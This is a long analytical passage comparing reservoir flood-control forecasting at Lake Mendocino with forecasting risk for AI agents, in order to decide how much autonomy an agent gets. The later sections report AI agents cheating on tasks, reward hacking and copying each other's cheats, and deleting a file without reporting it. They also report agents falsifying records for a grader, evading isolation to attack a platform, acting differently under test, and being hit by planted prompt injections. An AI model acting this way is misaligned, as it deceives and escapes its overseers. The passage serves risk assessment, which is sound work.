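The Corps began trying higher water levels before the assessment was finished. For water year 2018 it approved a minor deviation of 5% of the lake's capacity, though operators didn't formally use the new forecasting tools that year. For 2019 the Corps doubled the amount to 10%, or 11,650 acre-feet, and operators began to consult Hybrid EFO. Approval for that step took a year. DVIDS, the US military's media service, quotes Nick Malasavage of the Corps describing these as steps to "incrementally implement" the approach.

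The 2019 trial didn't save any water. The winter was wet, and forecasters didn't predict that an atmospheric river would stall over the basin in late February, so operators had less warning than they expected. They still managed the lake safely, but after high releases in March and early April, the lake was back at the level of the old curve.

The project team's analysis favored letting the lake start filling on February 15, but the Corps's San Francisco office was reluctant to allow this so soon after the forecast had underestimated a late-February storm. A new environmental review might also have delayed approval. The following year's trial, in 2020, therefore kept the same upper limit. Its only change made the plan safer by letting operators lower the lake below the old curve before a big storm if Sonoma Water agreed.

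The plan was meant for years like water year 2020. Only three atmospheric rivers came, all before mid-December, no rain fell in February, and total precipitation was 38% of average. In the similar winter of 2012–13, operators had released the early-season water and the region ran short. In 2020 they kept it, and by the end of winter the lake held over 11,000 acre-feet (19%) more than a model estimated it would have held under the old curve. Sonoma Water thinks the extra water probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021.

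Meanwhile, a website compared several plans every day, including full EFO, by applying each one strictly to a simulated lake with the same forecasts. Operators could see what a bolder plan would have done without trying it on the real dam. A company could test a formula for an agent's autonomy the same way, by recording which human approvals the formula would have waived while still requiring all of them.

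The Corps continued the trials through water year 2025. In that final year, operators lowered the lake in response to forecasts five times, according to Talbot and Yeates. Sonoma Water reports that the seven years of trials significantly benefited water supply without increasing flooding downstream.

The Corps gave operators more room as they gained experience, but it doesn't seem to have set a pass mark for each stage. Jasperse and colleagues suggest basing any future expansion on measurable improvements in forecast skill and in operators' confidence. They wanted skill measures that matched the confidence operators need, but nobody had developed them by 2020. It's reasonable to consider confidence, since operators who distrust a plan may not follow it, but a few mild winters can easily raise it.

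### What the 2025 manual allows

The Corps approved the new manual on October 8, 2025. The manual does not change the legal boundary between the water supply and the flood space. Sonoma Water still decides on releases when the lake is below that line, and the Corps decides when it is above. But the Corps's water manager may now keep water in the 11,650 acre-foot zone above the line instead of having to release it.

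Leaving the old boundary in place probably made the change easier to accept. Neither agency lost authority over its part of the lake, and a manager who distrusts a forecast can go back to the old curve.

The manual also differs from the Modified Hybrid that the committee recommended in 2020, which used 15-day ensemble forecasts and a formula for the release. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025), a notice about the draft, refers to five-day deterministic forecasts, which give a single best estimate of the flow, and states that the Corps's operators "retain full operational control and authority." A letter from the Western States Water Council (2025), written on the day of the approval, likewise describes a discretionary zone based on five-day forecasts.

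EFO is now advisory. Sonoma Water runs it at least once a day in winter and spring, and more often during large storms, then recommends releases for the Corps to consider. The manual therefore gives a person discretion, informed by forecasts, under a fixed ceiling, whereas under a strictly forecast-informed rule the formula would set the limit.

The simulations applied a formula exactly, while the trials tested what experienced operators did when given the formula's recommendations and a higher limit. The extra water could have come from the formula, the operators' judgment, or the higher limit. In a winter as dry as 2020, a fixed rule curve set 11,650 acre-feet higher might have saved about as much water. It would have been more dangerous in a wet winter, because operators wouldn't have lowered the lake before a storm. None of the five plans in the assessment was a higher fixed curve, so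 it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the forecasts.

Sonoma Water reports that operators increased storage in Lake Mendocino by 20% in water year 2026, the first under the new manual. Including Lake Sonoma, where the Corps is allowing smaller deviations, the extra water totaled 33,000 acre-feet.

### National policy

US policy has moved from permitting forecasts to requiring them where possible. The Corps's 2016 regulation allowed forecasts mainly for planning. Talbot and Yeates point out that it didn't specify how to put the change into practice, which the research at Lake Mendocino and other dams was meant to work out.

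The Water Resources Development Act of 2024 is firmer, stating that when the Corps updates a dam's manual, it "shall, to the maximum extent practicable, incorporate the use of forecast-informed reservoir operations." This includes dams that the Corps doesn't own but whose flood operations it regulates. The requirement takes effect only when the Corps updates a manual, which can take decades, as it did at Lake Mendocino. The word "practicable" leaves room for exceptions. The Western States Water Council, which supports the approach, says that poor rainfall forecasts still limit its use in many of its member states.

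Talbot and Yeates value the extra water at $124.8 million through 2026, compared with $93.4 million spent on research and development. The benefits come from Lake Mendocino, Lake Sonoma and Prado Dam in southern California, and they depend heavily on the weather. At the two northern lakes, the estimate ranges from $11 million in 2020 to $29 million in 2026, with nothing listed for 2021 or 2022. The comparison leaves out any change in flood damage, which would matter most if the approach ever failed.

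### The flood that hasn't come

The published results from real operation at Lake Mendocino don't include a very large flood. The dam's designers expected a 2% chance each winter of a flood that reaches the spillway. At that rate, the eight winters from 2019 to 2026 had about a 15% chance of including one, so eight good winters would be likely even under a plan that would fail badly in such a flood.

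The artificial floods partly fill this gap, and the plan with a ceiling does better in them. However, no real forecasts existed for these storms, so the researchers scaled up the forecast ensembles along with the storms. Nobody knows whether forecasters would predict a one-in-500-year storm as well as these scaled forecasts assume, and they missed the much smaller storm that stalled in February 2019.

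A company whose agent has had more autonomy for eight months without an incident knows similarly little about rare failures. It can stage some, for instance by planting malicious instructions in a document the agent will read. But it still has to guess how much warning its risk estimate would give before a real attack.

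## How good must a forecast be before it should move a limit?

Reservoir operators who hold extra water because of a forecast need enough warning to release it before a storm. The forecast also has to be right when a mistake would be expensive, which is harder than being right on average. Acting on it has to save more than it costs. A forecast that meteorologists would call skillful can still fail any of these requirements.

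### Enough warning to undo the decision

At Lake Mendocino, Talbot and Yeates allow two days for releasing the extra water and one to three for it to flow past Guerneville. Forecasters therefore have to predict heavy storms with reasonable skill three to five days ahead. The general requirement is:

skillful lead time ≥ time to remove the extra exposure + time for its effects to pass

The skillful lead time is how far ahead the forecast is still good enough to act on. The extra exposure is whatever operators have added because they trusted the forecast, which here is the water above the old curve.

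The inequality also shows how much extra water a forecast can justify holding. Operators can release about 5,000 acre-feet a day. If forecasts are skillful five days ahead and the water needs three days to pass Guerneville, two days remain for releases, so operators can hold about 10,000 extra acre-feet. With four days of skill, they could hold 5,000. The manual's limit of 11,650 is close to the five-day figure, although the Corps calculated it as 10% of the lake's capacity.

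For an AI agent, removing the exposure means deciding to withdraw autonomy, restoring the approval step and finding people to do the approving. The effects of actions the agent has already taken also have to pass. Suppose a coding agent has been merging changes without review, and the company wants every change checked before a big launch. Restoring the approval step takes a minute, but engineers need two days to review what the agent has already merged, so the company needs at least two days' warning. If the agent had only been reading files, a minute's warning might be enough. The company might then not need a forecast, because it could wait for signs of trouble before acting, provided the signs appeared before the harm.

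Many dams couldn't meet the requirement. Talbot and Yeates map how well forecasters predicted the heaviest 5% of precipitation across the United States from 2000 to 2019, one to three days ahead. They measure skill by taking all the occasions when heavy rain was forecast, fell, or both, and calculating the share when both happened. Skill was highest in the West, where heavy rain comes mainly from atmospheric rivers running into mountains. It was also fairly high in New England and the mid-Atlantic states, but lower in the central states and the Southeast, where more of the rain comes from thunderstorms and tropical weather. Even this map covers shorter lead times than Lake Mendocino needs. When the Corps screens other dams, it looks for short required lead times as well as good forecasts, because a reservoir that operators can lower in a day can use forecasts that would be useless for one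 that takes longer.

Beyond the minimum, looking further ahead helps only if the forecast is still accurate. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (Zanutto, Ficchì and colleagues, 2025) tests an algorithm that chooses which forecasts to use at Lake Como in Italy, where operators balance floods along the shore against water for farms and hydropower. The available forecasts looked from a day to several months ahead. With perfect forecasts, the algorithm favored those 20 to 25 days ahead. With real ones, it consistently chose a three-day forecast from a locally calibrated model, and adding a second, longer forecast helped only slightly. The longer forecasts were ensembles, which give a range of possible outcomes, while the three-day forecast was a single best estimate, so accuracy mattered more at Lake Como than having that range.

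### Accuracy at the right moments

Forecasters usually report skill as an average over many years. In *Complex relationship between seasonal streamflow forecast skill and value in reservoir operations*, Turner, Bennett and colleagues (2017) tested whether a better average leads to better decisions. They used inflow records from 1982 to 2010 for four Australian reservoirs and generated 1,000 synthetic 12-month forecasts for each reservoir, with errors ranging from none to very large.

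The researchers simulated two ways of running each reservoir. In the first, operators looked up each month's release in a table, using the lake's level and the month. The table was a demanding benchmark because the researchers had optimized it for the river's past flows. In the second, operators used the forecast to plan a year of releases, carried out the first month's, and planned again when the next forecast arrived.

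The researchers also gave the operators one of two goals, each with its own monthly penalty:

- **Steady supply.** The penalty was (1 − R/D)², where R is the water released and D is the demand. It applied only when R fell short of D.
- **Steady level.** The penalty was (1 − S/T)², where S is the water in the lake and T is the target, set at 75% of capacity.

Squaring each month's shortage makes one big shortage worse than several small ones. A single month with half the water needed counts as 0.25, while five months that are each 10% short count as 0.05 in total. An operator who expects a drought should therefore make small cuts to supply early, so a forecast could help.

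Perfect forecasts reduced total penalties by 40% to 60% when the goal was steady supply and by 20% to 40% when it was a steady level. The two goals differed much more once the forecasts contained errors. At Burrinjuck, one of the four sites, forecasts with an error setting of 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced penalties by 24% to 26% for level, but results for supply ranged from a 40% improvement to a 5% loss. At Serpentine, with an error setting of 0.3, results for supply ranged from 50% better than the table to 50% worse.

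Storage explains the difference. To keep the lake level, operators have to adjust the release every month, so they use the forecast hundreds of times and its good and bad months average out. To keep supply steady, they can release what people need as long as the lake has plenty of water. The forecast matters only when the lake is low and they have to decide whether to cut supply, which in these simulations happened mostly during a single long drought in the 2000s. Over so few months, a forecast with a good average record can do worse than a poor one that happens to be right.

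Turner and colleagues found the same problem with a real forecasting system. They modeled 32 hypothetical reservoirs, eight sizes on each river, all with the goal of steady supply. The forecasts beat the table at 25 of them. On the Serpentine, the same forecasts helped a reservoir that had to supply half of the river's average flow but hurt a larger one that had to supply 80%. At the larger reservoir, a poor forecast in late 2008 led the simulated operators to keep supplying the full amount, and a severe shortage followed a few months later.

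The researchers recommend checking how consistent a forecast's skill is. They drew 5,000 random blocks of each length from one to six years from the record and calculated the skill within each block. No site had reliably positive skill over one-year blocks. Two sites did over three-year blocks, and the other two, including Serpentine, needed five. A manager there could have used a forecast that was good on average and still had several bad years in a row.

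Some autonomy limits resemble the steady-level case. If a company adjusts an agent's approval requirements every day to match its reviewers' workload, it will soon find out whether its forecasts of that workload are any good. A limit that it would tighten only when it expected a rare attack is more like the supply case, because the company would hardly ever act on the forecast.

In *Unfolding the relationship between seasonal forecast skill and value in hydropower production*, Lee, Ng and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for 735 hydropower dams worldwide. Compared with optimized rules, perfect seasonal forecasts increased electricity production at 94% of the dams. Realistic forecasts increased it at only 25%, by an average of 2.3%, even though their skill was fair at most sites. In the worst case, production fell by 24%.

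A dam's benefit depended on its design as well as the forecast. A reservoir that takes more than ten months to fill was unlikely to benefit much even from perfect forecasts, because it can absorb a wet or dry season. Dams whose rivers often carry more water than the turbines can use could tolerate larger errors, since operators would run the turbines at full power whether the forecast was somewhat too high or too low.

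Forecasts also seemed to add less at some small dams where operators made decisions weekly instead of monthly. Lee and colleagues suggest that more frequent decisions allowed more chances to correct errors under the rules. This is probably relevant to agents, since a company that can adjust permissions every hour has less need to predict next week.

Like the simulations of Kanogawa Dam, these results suggest that a well-designed fixed rule can be hard to beat. They don't show that forecasts would fail for flood control at three-quarters of dams. Lee and colleagues measured electricity generation and used simple statistical forecasts up to seven months ahead, while operators at Lake Mendocino look a few days ahead for storms.

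### Weighing false alarms against misses

Any real forecast will sometimes raise a false alarm, so the company also needs to know how high the risk must be before acting is worthwhile. Let C be the cost of withdrawing an agent's autonomy for a day, L the loss from an incident, and p the probability of an incident that day if the autonomy stays in place. Withdrawing costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs pL on average. If withdrawing always prevents the loss, it is the cheaper choice when

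C < pL, or equivalently p > C/L.

*Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, from the European weather forecasting center ECMWF, gives the same rule for protecting against bad weather. Companies should therefore base their risk tolerance on their costs, and two companies with the same forecast can reasonably choose different tolerances.

For example, suppose that the company loses 1 unit for each day it withdraws autonomy and 50 units for each incident. It should withdraw autonomy when the day's risk of an incident is above 1/50, or 2%. Suppose also that 1% of days are dangerous, meaning that an incident will happen unless the company withdraws autonomy. Without a forecast, its best estimate of the risk is 1% every day. That is below 2%, so it should never withdraw autonomy, and it will lose an average of 0.50 units a day to incidents, compared with 1 unit a day if it always withdrew.

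The company then gets a forecast that catches 60% of dangerous days but also raises false alarms on 5% of safe ones. Its average daily cost has three parts:

- Withdrawing on dangerous days costs 0.01 × 0.60 × 1 = 0.006.
- False alarms cost 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0495.
- Missed dangers cost 0.01 × 0.40 × 50 = 0.20.

The total is about 0.26, roughly half the total from never withdrawing. If the forecast caught only 10% of dangerous days, the total would be about 0.50, the same as without the forecast.

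The useful forecast might not seem very good to the people working with it. It would make the company withdraw autonomy about 20 times a year, and about 18 of those would be false alarms. But when it raises an alarm, the chance of an incident is 11%, well above the 2% threshold. The forecast is right on about 95% of days. A forecast that never raised an alarm would have no value, even though it would be right on 99% of days.

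*Predictability and economic value* turns this comparison into a score:

V = (cost without the forecast − cost with it) / (cost without the forecast − cost with a perfect one)

The cost without the forecast is the lower of the costs of always acting and never acting. With a perfect forecast, the company would withdraw only on the dangerous 1% of days, at an average cost of 0.01 a day. The score is (0.50 − 0.26) / (0.50 − 0.01), or about 0.5, so the company gets about half the benefit of a perfect forecast.

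The same forecast can become useless when an incident costs more. The table gives the average daily cost for two sizes of loss, keeping false alarms at 5% of safe days:

| Policy | Incident costs 50 | Incident costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Never withdraw | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Always withdraw | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forecast catches 10% of dangerous days | 0.50 | 4.55 |
| Forecast catches 60% | 0.26 | 2.06 |
| Forecast catches 90% | 0.11 | 0.56 |

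When an incident costs 500, the threshold falls to 0.2%. The ordinary risk of 1% is above that, so the company should withhold the autonomy every day unless a forecast gives good reason not to. Following the forecast that catches 60% of dangerous days now costs twice as much as a permanent limit. To do better than the limit, the forecast would have to catch more than 81%. If it gives probabilities, the company could also withhold autonomy at a lower probability, which would catch more dangerous days but raise more false alarms. This is a fairly strong argument for keeping a fixed limit on an agent's most damaging actions, even when the company's forecast is good enough for routine ones.

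The calculation assumes that withdrawing autonomy prevents the whole loss. If tired reviewers catch only half of the dangerous actions, the company gets half the benefit for the same cost, and the threshold doubles from 2% to 4%. The calculation also treats each day separately. PreventionWeb's *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* summarizes a study that allows for losses that compound and for users who lose trust after repeated false alarms. The study found that a forecast's value depends heavily on the assumptions about compounding. An average can also mislead a company that couldn't survive one very large loss, even a rare one.

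The rule also assumes that the company must act now or never, whereas Ensemble Forecast Operations tolerates more risk from distant storms. *Synthetic Ensemble Forecasts* (Brodeur, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tuned a version of it for a simulated Oroville Dam. A single forecast of an overflow triggers a release if the storm is a day or two away, but at six days at least 40% of the forecasts in the ensemble must show one.

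### Testing a policy on forecasts nobody made

A company or dam operator has to estimate hit rates and false alarms from past forecasts. Dam engineers use hindcasts for this, but a hindcast normally covers only the last 30 to 40 years and contains one sequence of forecasts for each storm. If the forecasts for the biggest flood happened to give good warning, a policy tuned to the hindcast will look safer than it is.

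Synthetic forecasts let engineers ask what would have happened if the forecast had gone wrong in some other plausible way. Brodeur and colleagues make them in three steps:

1. Take the amount of water that actually flowed into the lake over the 15 days after a given date.
2. Find 30 periods in the hindcast with similar flows, and pick one at random.
3. Take the forecasts for that period and scale them to the flow being tested. If the earlier flow was 100 and the forecast was 80, a flow of 150 gets a forecast of 120, which is also 20% too low.

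Engineers limit the scaling, partly because dividing by a flow near zero would produce absurd forecasts. Repeating the steps gives many different forecasts of the same flood. They can also do this for floods from before the hindcast began, as long as someone measured the flow.

The researchers tested their Oroville policy on the flood of January 1997, the largest on record there. With the hindcast they had used to tune the policy, operators lowered the lake just enough to avoid a spill. With 100 sets of synthetic forecasts for the same flood, the lake spilled in 38. A good result can therefore depend heavily on one lucky sequence of forecasts. The 38% rate doesn't apply to the real dam, because the researchers deliberately made the test harsh by giving the simulated lake no permanent flood space.

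Synthetic forecasts can be unrealistic. With an older method of generating them, the simulated lake spilled in all 100 sets. Brodeur and colleagues tested for realism by comparing the simulated lake levels and releases with those produced by the real hindcast. If the synthetic forecasts are realistic, the hindcast's results should look like one more random draw from the synthetic results. The newer method generally came closer to this than the older one at the five California sites they studied.

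CW3E's *Comparing the Robustness of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies under Forecast Uncertainty* (2026) describes a study of Oroville in which Will Taylor and colleagues used the method to compare policies. They scaled up four past floods and calculated how much flood space each policy would need to handle them. A policy that recalculated the best plan every day did well with the original hindcast, but its results varied widely across 100 sets of synthetic forecasts. A simpler rule, based on the inflow expected over the next five days, was less sensitive to forecast errors but generally needed more flood space. For floods smaller than a one-in-300-year event, nearly all the forecast-based policies needed much less space than the dam keeps empty now.

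Taylor and colleagues also found that the weight a policy gave to flood risk often mattered more than the choice of policy. Tuning Ensemble Forecast Operations on synthetic forecasts seemed to make it more reliable with new forecasts. CW3E considers the method mature enough for assessing real dams and updating their manuals, and engineers are starting to use it in assessments at Lake Sonoma and two other sites.

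A company could run a rougher version of this test on an agent by taking its records of past incidents, delaying each warning by a day or halving the estimated risk, and counting how many incidents would then have happened while the agent still had its extra autonomy. The test would need a long record, though. Brodeur and colleagues report that synthetic forecasts start to get worse with less than 15 years of hindcasts and much worse with less than five. The hindcasts should also come from a single version of the forecasting model, because archived forecasts mix the errors of old and new versions. A company that replaces the model behind its agent every few months may have only a few months of comparable records.

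## Can the risk from an AI agent be forecast well enough?

A company that wants to tie an agent's autonomy to its risk has to estimate that risk from tests before deployment, monitoring while the agent works, and counts of past incidents. These sources reveal common failures fairly well, but they provide much less evidence about the rare, serious failures that autonomy limits mostly exist to prevent.

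### What a company can measure

A company can test an agent before giving it access to real systems. Some tests measure capability, which affects how bad a failure could be. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its models, covers capabilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as well as the ability to improve AI systems. Other tests measure conduct, which affects how likely a failure is. Testers give an agent tasks and count how often it breaks the rules.

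In July 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a test of cheating by five AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models had to solve hacking tasks in simulated systems, and AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules prohibited. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), the share of runs with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4.

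AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used to read the transcripts may have missed some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own study of agents that cheat on tests. Asking the agents isn't a good substitute, because the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time when AISI asked them afterward, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

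Monitoring covers real work, but the person or program doing it may have to find one bad command in a very long log. Meta built a benchmark called HackBench to measure how well AI models can do this. As 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes, it contains 169 logs of research agents that cheated, 41 of them real cases and 128 with cheating that the researchers inserted. The logs average 264 commands, and typically only one is a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, got an F1 score of about 65 out of 100. F1 combines the share of cheats a model finds with the share of its accusations that are correct, so if the two were equal, both would be 65%. All but two of the models scored below 53. (Pointing to the exact command is harder than noticing that something in a log is wrong, which may be enough for some companies.)

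Incident counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports from users and classifies 121 of them as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and there is no figure for how much work agents did in total, so the 121 could come from a million tasks or ten billion. If the number doubles next year, agents may have become worse, or twice as many people may be using them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, is selective. It includes 18 incidents from METR's own tests but leaves out some of the attempts at cheating that METR found in them.

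A company knows how many actions its own agent has taken, which these public collections don't record, so it can calculate a failure rate even if the agent hasn't failed yet.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each action, and the actions are independent. The probability of n actions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean record is very unlikely. Statisticians therefore look for the failure rate at which a record this good would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

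(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

At the coding example's threshold of 500 deployments without a rollback, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. The agent may fail much less often than that, but the company can't rule out a failure rate of about one in 170 deployments.

Showing that serious errors are rare enough takes a far longer record. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and the company can tolerate one serious error every 100 days. That is one error in 200,000 actions, or 5 in a million. For 3/n to be that low, n must be 600,000. Engineers would have to review every action for 300 days and find no serious error.

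The required period is always about three times the interval between tolerable errors. A company that can accept only one serious error in ten years would need 30 years of clean records.

Even a good agent could easily fail this test. An agent that averages one serious error every 100 days, exactly the tolerable rate, has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 days without one. To have a 90% chance, it would need to average one serious error in nearly eight years. If engineers find one error during the test, the company needs about 474 days in total to reach the same bound.

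Reviewing all 2,000 actions at a minute each would take 33 hours a day, or about four engineers working full-time. The company could reduce this work a lot by identifying in advance which actions can cause serious harm. If only 16 of the 2,000 can cause serious harm, engineers need to review 4,800 actions instead of 600,000. The review would still take 300 days, because the agent takes only 16 such actions a day.

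The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only a share c, the bound becomes 3/(c × n). With c at 65%, the 300 days become about 460. Some errors, such as outages, are obvious without review, but a data leak may not be.

Dam engineers would have the same problem if they had only their operating record. After eight winters at Lake Mendocino without a very large flood, they couldn't use the same calculation to rule out a 31% chance of one each winter. (This figure uses the exact formula because 3/n is too rough for so few trials.) They can put the chance much lower because they also have older flood records and models of how the river behaves. A company needs comparable evidence from outside its agent's record.

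### Measured rates of cheating

Public tests could supply some of that evidence. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published results for 20 models on reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks by cheating. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

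The table combines figures from Gray Swan and Faisal:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These results can help a company choose between models when the gap is large. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too big to be chance, and an agent that cheats in most of these scenarios will probably cheat in similar situations at work. Smaller gaps are less informative. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may or may not cheat less than Gemini 4 Neon.

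A company can't tell from these rates how often the agent will cheat in its own office. An average of 0.8% could mean that the agent cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If the company's work resembles that one scenario, its risk is 25 times the published average.

The results also don't carry over well from one kind of failure to another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. On cheating, the seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company worried about planted instructions could therefore choose the wrong model if it looked only at the results on cheating.

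The best rate in the table is far above 5 in a million. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since a run contains many actions and most cheating does no serious harm. But a tester would need 600,000 runs with no cheating to show that a model cheats in fewer than 5 in a million.

### A new model and a new record

A company that replaces the model behind its agent can't assume that the old model's record still applies. The cheating rate that Gray Swan measured fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the older model's record was a poor guide to the newer one. A company that switched from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, perhaps to save money, would instead see its agent's rate on this test more than double.

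When a company replaces an agent's model, it changes the behavior that it was trying to predict. Meteorologists don't have this problem, because replacing a forecasting model doesn't change the storms. They can run the new model on past weather, as in the hindcast for Lake Mendocino.

Waiting 300 days for every model would often leave the company with a record for a model it no longer wants to use. It could keep using the old model, but it would then miss improvements in safety as well as capability. For example, keeping the old model instead of switching to Claude Opus 5 would have meant accepting more than three times as much cheating, at least on Gray Swan's test.

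### When many copies fail together

Running many copies of the agent at once saves time but doesn't provide the independent trials that the bound requires. Thirty copies would take 600,000 actions in ten days instead of 300 days, but they would share the same model's flaws and work during the same ten days. If the agent makes serious errors only when engineers rebuild the payment system, and nobody rebuilds it in those ten days, none of the thirty records will show a serious error.

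Shared flaws also make failures harder to handle. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious error on any day. If the errors are independent, reviewers see about one a day. If all the agents fail under the same conditions, reviewers may see nothing for 999 days and then 1,000 errors at once. The average is the same in both cases, so a company that tracks only the average could be unprepared for 1,000 errors in a day.

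Agents that can see each other's work may copy each other's misconduct. Vaid (2026) tested this with six frontier models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% of agents still cheated.

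A much larger failure of this kind happened in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them made contact with each other, and about 700 went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. METR says the agents achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone.

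It's hard to see how anyone could have used rates for single agents to predict that 700 agents would join the same attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI was running, attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's runs. A company that knew this figure would have had good reason to expect some rule-breaking, but no basis for estimating the chance of such an attack, because each of AISI's runs involved only one agent. To estimate that chance, testers would have to run agents in groups, at something like the scale the company plans to use.

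### When the agent knows it's a test

An AI agent may behave better if it can tell it is being tested, which would make the company's estimate of its risk too low.

Two findings from 2026 suggest that agents respond to how they expect people to judge them. In Vaid's experiments, nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", and fewer copied the same cheat when it was labelled "rejected". In the July break-in, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents wrongly believed that a grader would read the transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. The incidents in METR's earlier catalogue were less worrying in this respect, since none involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence.

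Neither finding measures the gap between an agent's behavior in tests and in ordinary use. Agents could also behave worse in tests than in ordinary use. Many of the agents that made contact in July had tasks that were impossible by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway. One of AISI's tasks was also impossible because of a configuration error, and the model kept trying until it reached an internet service outside AISI's systems and set off a security alert. An agent with ordinary, solvable work may have less reason to cheat than one in a faulty test.

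If the agent does behave better in tests, the 3/n bound can be far too low. Suppose a company runs 600,000 test actions without a serious error, but the agent recognizes 90% of them as tests and is careful only then. Only the other 60,000 show how it normally behaves. The real bound is therefore 50 in a million, ten times the tolerable rate, but the company can't tell this from the test results.

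A company can get some protection by having engineers review a random sample of the agent's real work and check whether minor violations are about as common there as in tests. If they are clearly more common in real work, the company shouldn't trust the test results on serious errors either.

### What researchers can do with agents but not with storms

Researchers can repeat an agent's task as often as they can afford to, changing one thing at a time, whereas nobody can repeat the storm of February 1986 with slightly warmer air. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which made the effect of a single label measurable. This kind of work can be expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in its investigation of the July break-in.

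Researchers can also make failures easier to count. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes coding tasks with deliberate loopholes and software that records when an agent uses one, so no human or AI reviewer has to find it in a log. The tasks also let researchers check whether a warning in the agent's instructions prevents only the cheats it mentions or others as well.

For a company, the biggest benefit is that it can create dangerous conditions instead of waiting for them. The risk from one kind of danger has two parts:

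risk per action = how often the danger arises × how often the agent fails when it does

Suppose the danger is a planted instruction, and the agent meets one in every 10,000 actions. To keep the risk below 5 in a million per action, the agent must obey fewer than 5% of the planted instructions it meets. By the 3/n bound, the company can show this with 60 tests in which the agent ignores the planted instruction every time. Without these tests, it would have to review 600,000 ordinary actions and find no failures.

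The 60 tests must be different enough to count as independent, since the same trick repeated 60 times shows little more than one test would. They also cover only one danger, so the company needs separate tests for each of the others and has to add up the risks. Its total will leave out any danger that nobody thought of, such as 700 agents working together.

How often a danger arises can also change quickly. If attackers start targeting the company and one action in 100 involves a planted instruction, the risk could be as high as 500 in a million, or one serious error a day, even though the agent and its test results haven't changed.

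That suggests a more promising way to use a forecast. At a dam, engineers know fairly well how a given inflow affects the lake, and forecasters predict the inflow. A company could use tests to learn how its agent responds to dangerous conditions, then forecast how common those conditions will be this week. Reports of new attacks, a major product launch or a rebuild of the payment system would raise the estimate. The company would still have to estimate how often attackers will strike, and attackers, unlike storms, can adapt to its defenses.

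### Estimating risk while the agent works

Some researchers want to estimate risk from the agent's own recent behavior. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, start from the observation that an agent can stay within its permissions and still become unsafe as its behavior changes. Their system, RiskGate, is meant to allow an action only if

S ≥ B + ε

S is an estimate of the agent's ability to act correctly, based on what the system can observe. B is a cautious estimate of the risk it can't observe directly, and ε is a safety margin. B has three parts:

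- **Drift.** The system compares the agent's recent mix of actions with its normal mix. If an agent that mostly checks account balances starts making many transfers, this part rises.
- **Bias.** The system compares how often it blocks actions for one group of customers with how often it does so for everyone else.
- **Suspicious sequences.** The system looks for a series of actions that are harmless one by one but not together.

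In the paper's first example, an agent tries to make five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 threshold for a second approval. After four transfers, the drift measure is at 0.002, far below its alarm level of 0.085. The check on sequences blocks the fifth transfer because the five would total $24,000. A coding agent could cause a similar problem with several three-line changes that are each too small to need approval but together rewrite the login page.

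RiskGate also tries to look ahead. For drift, bias and the stability of its own settings, it calculates how much room is left before the limit:

margin = (limit − current value) / limit

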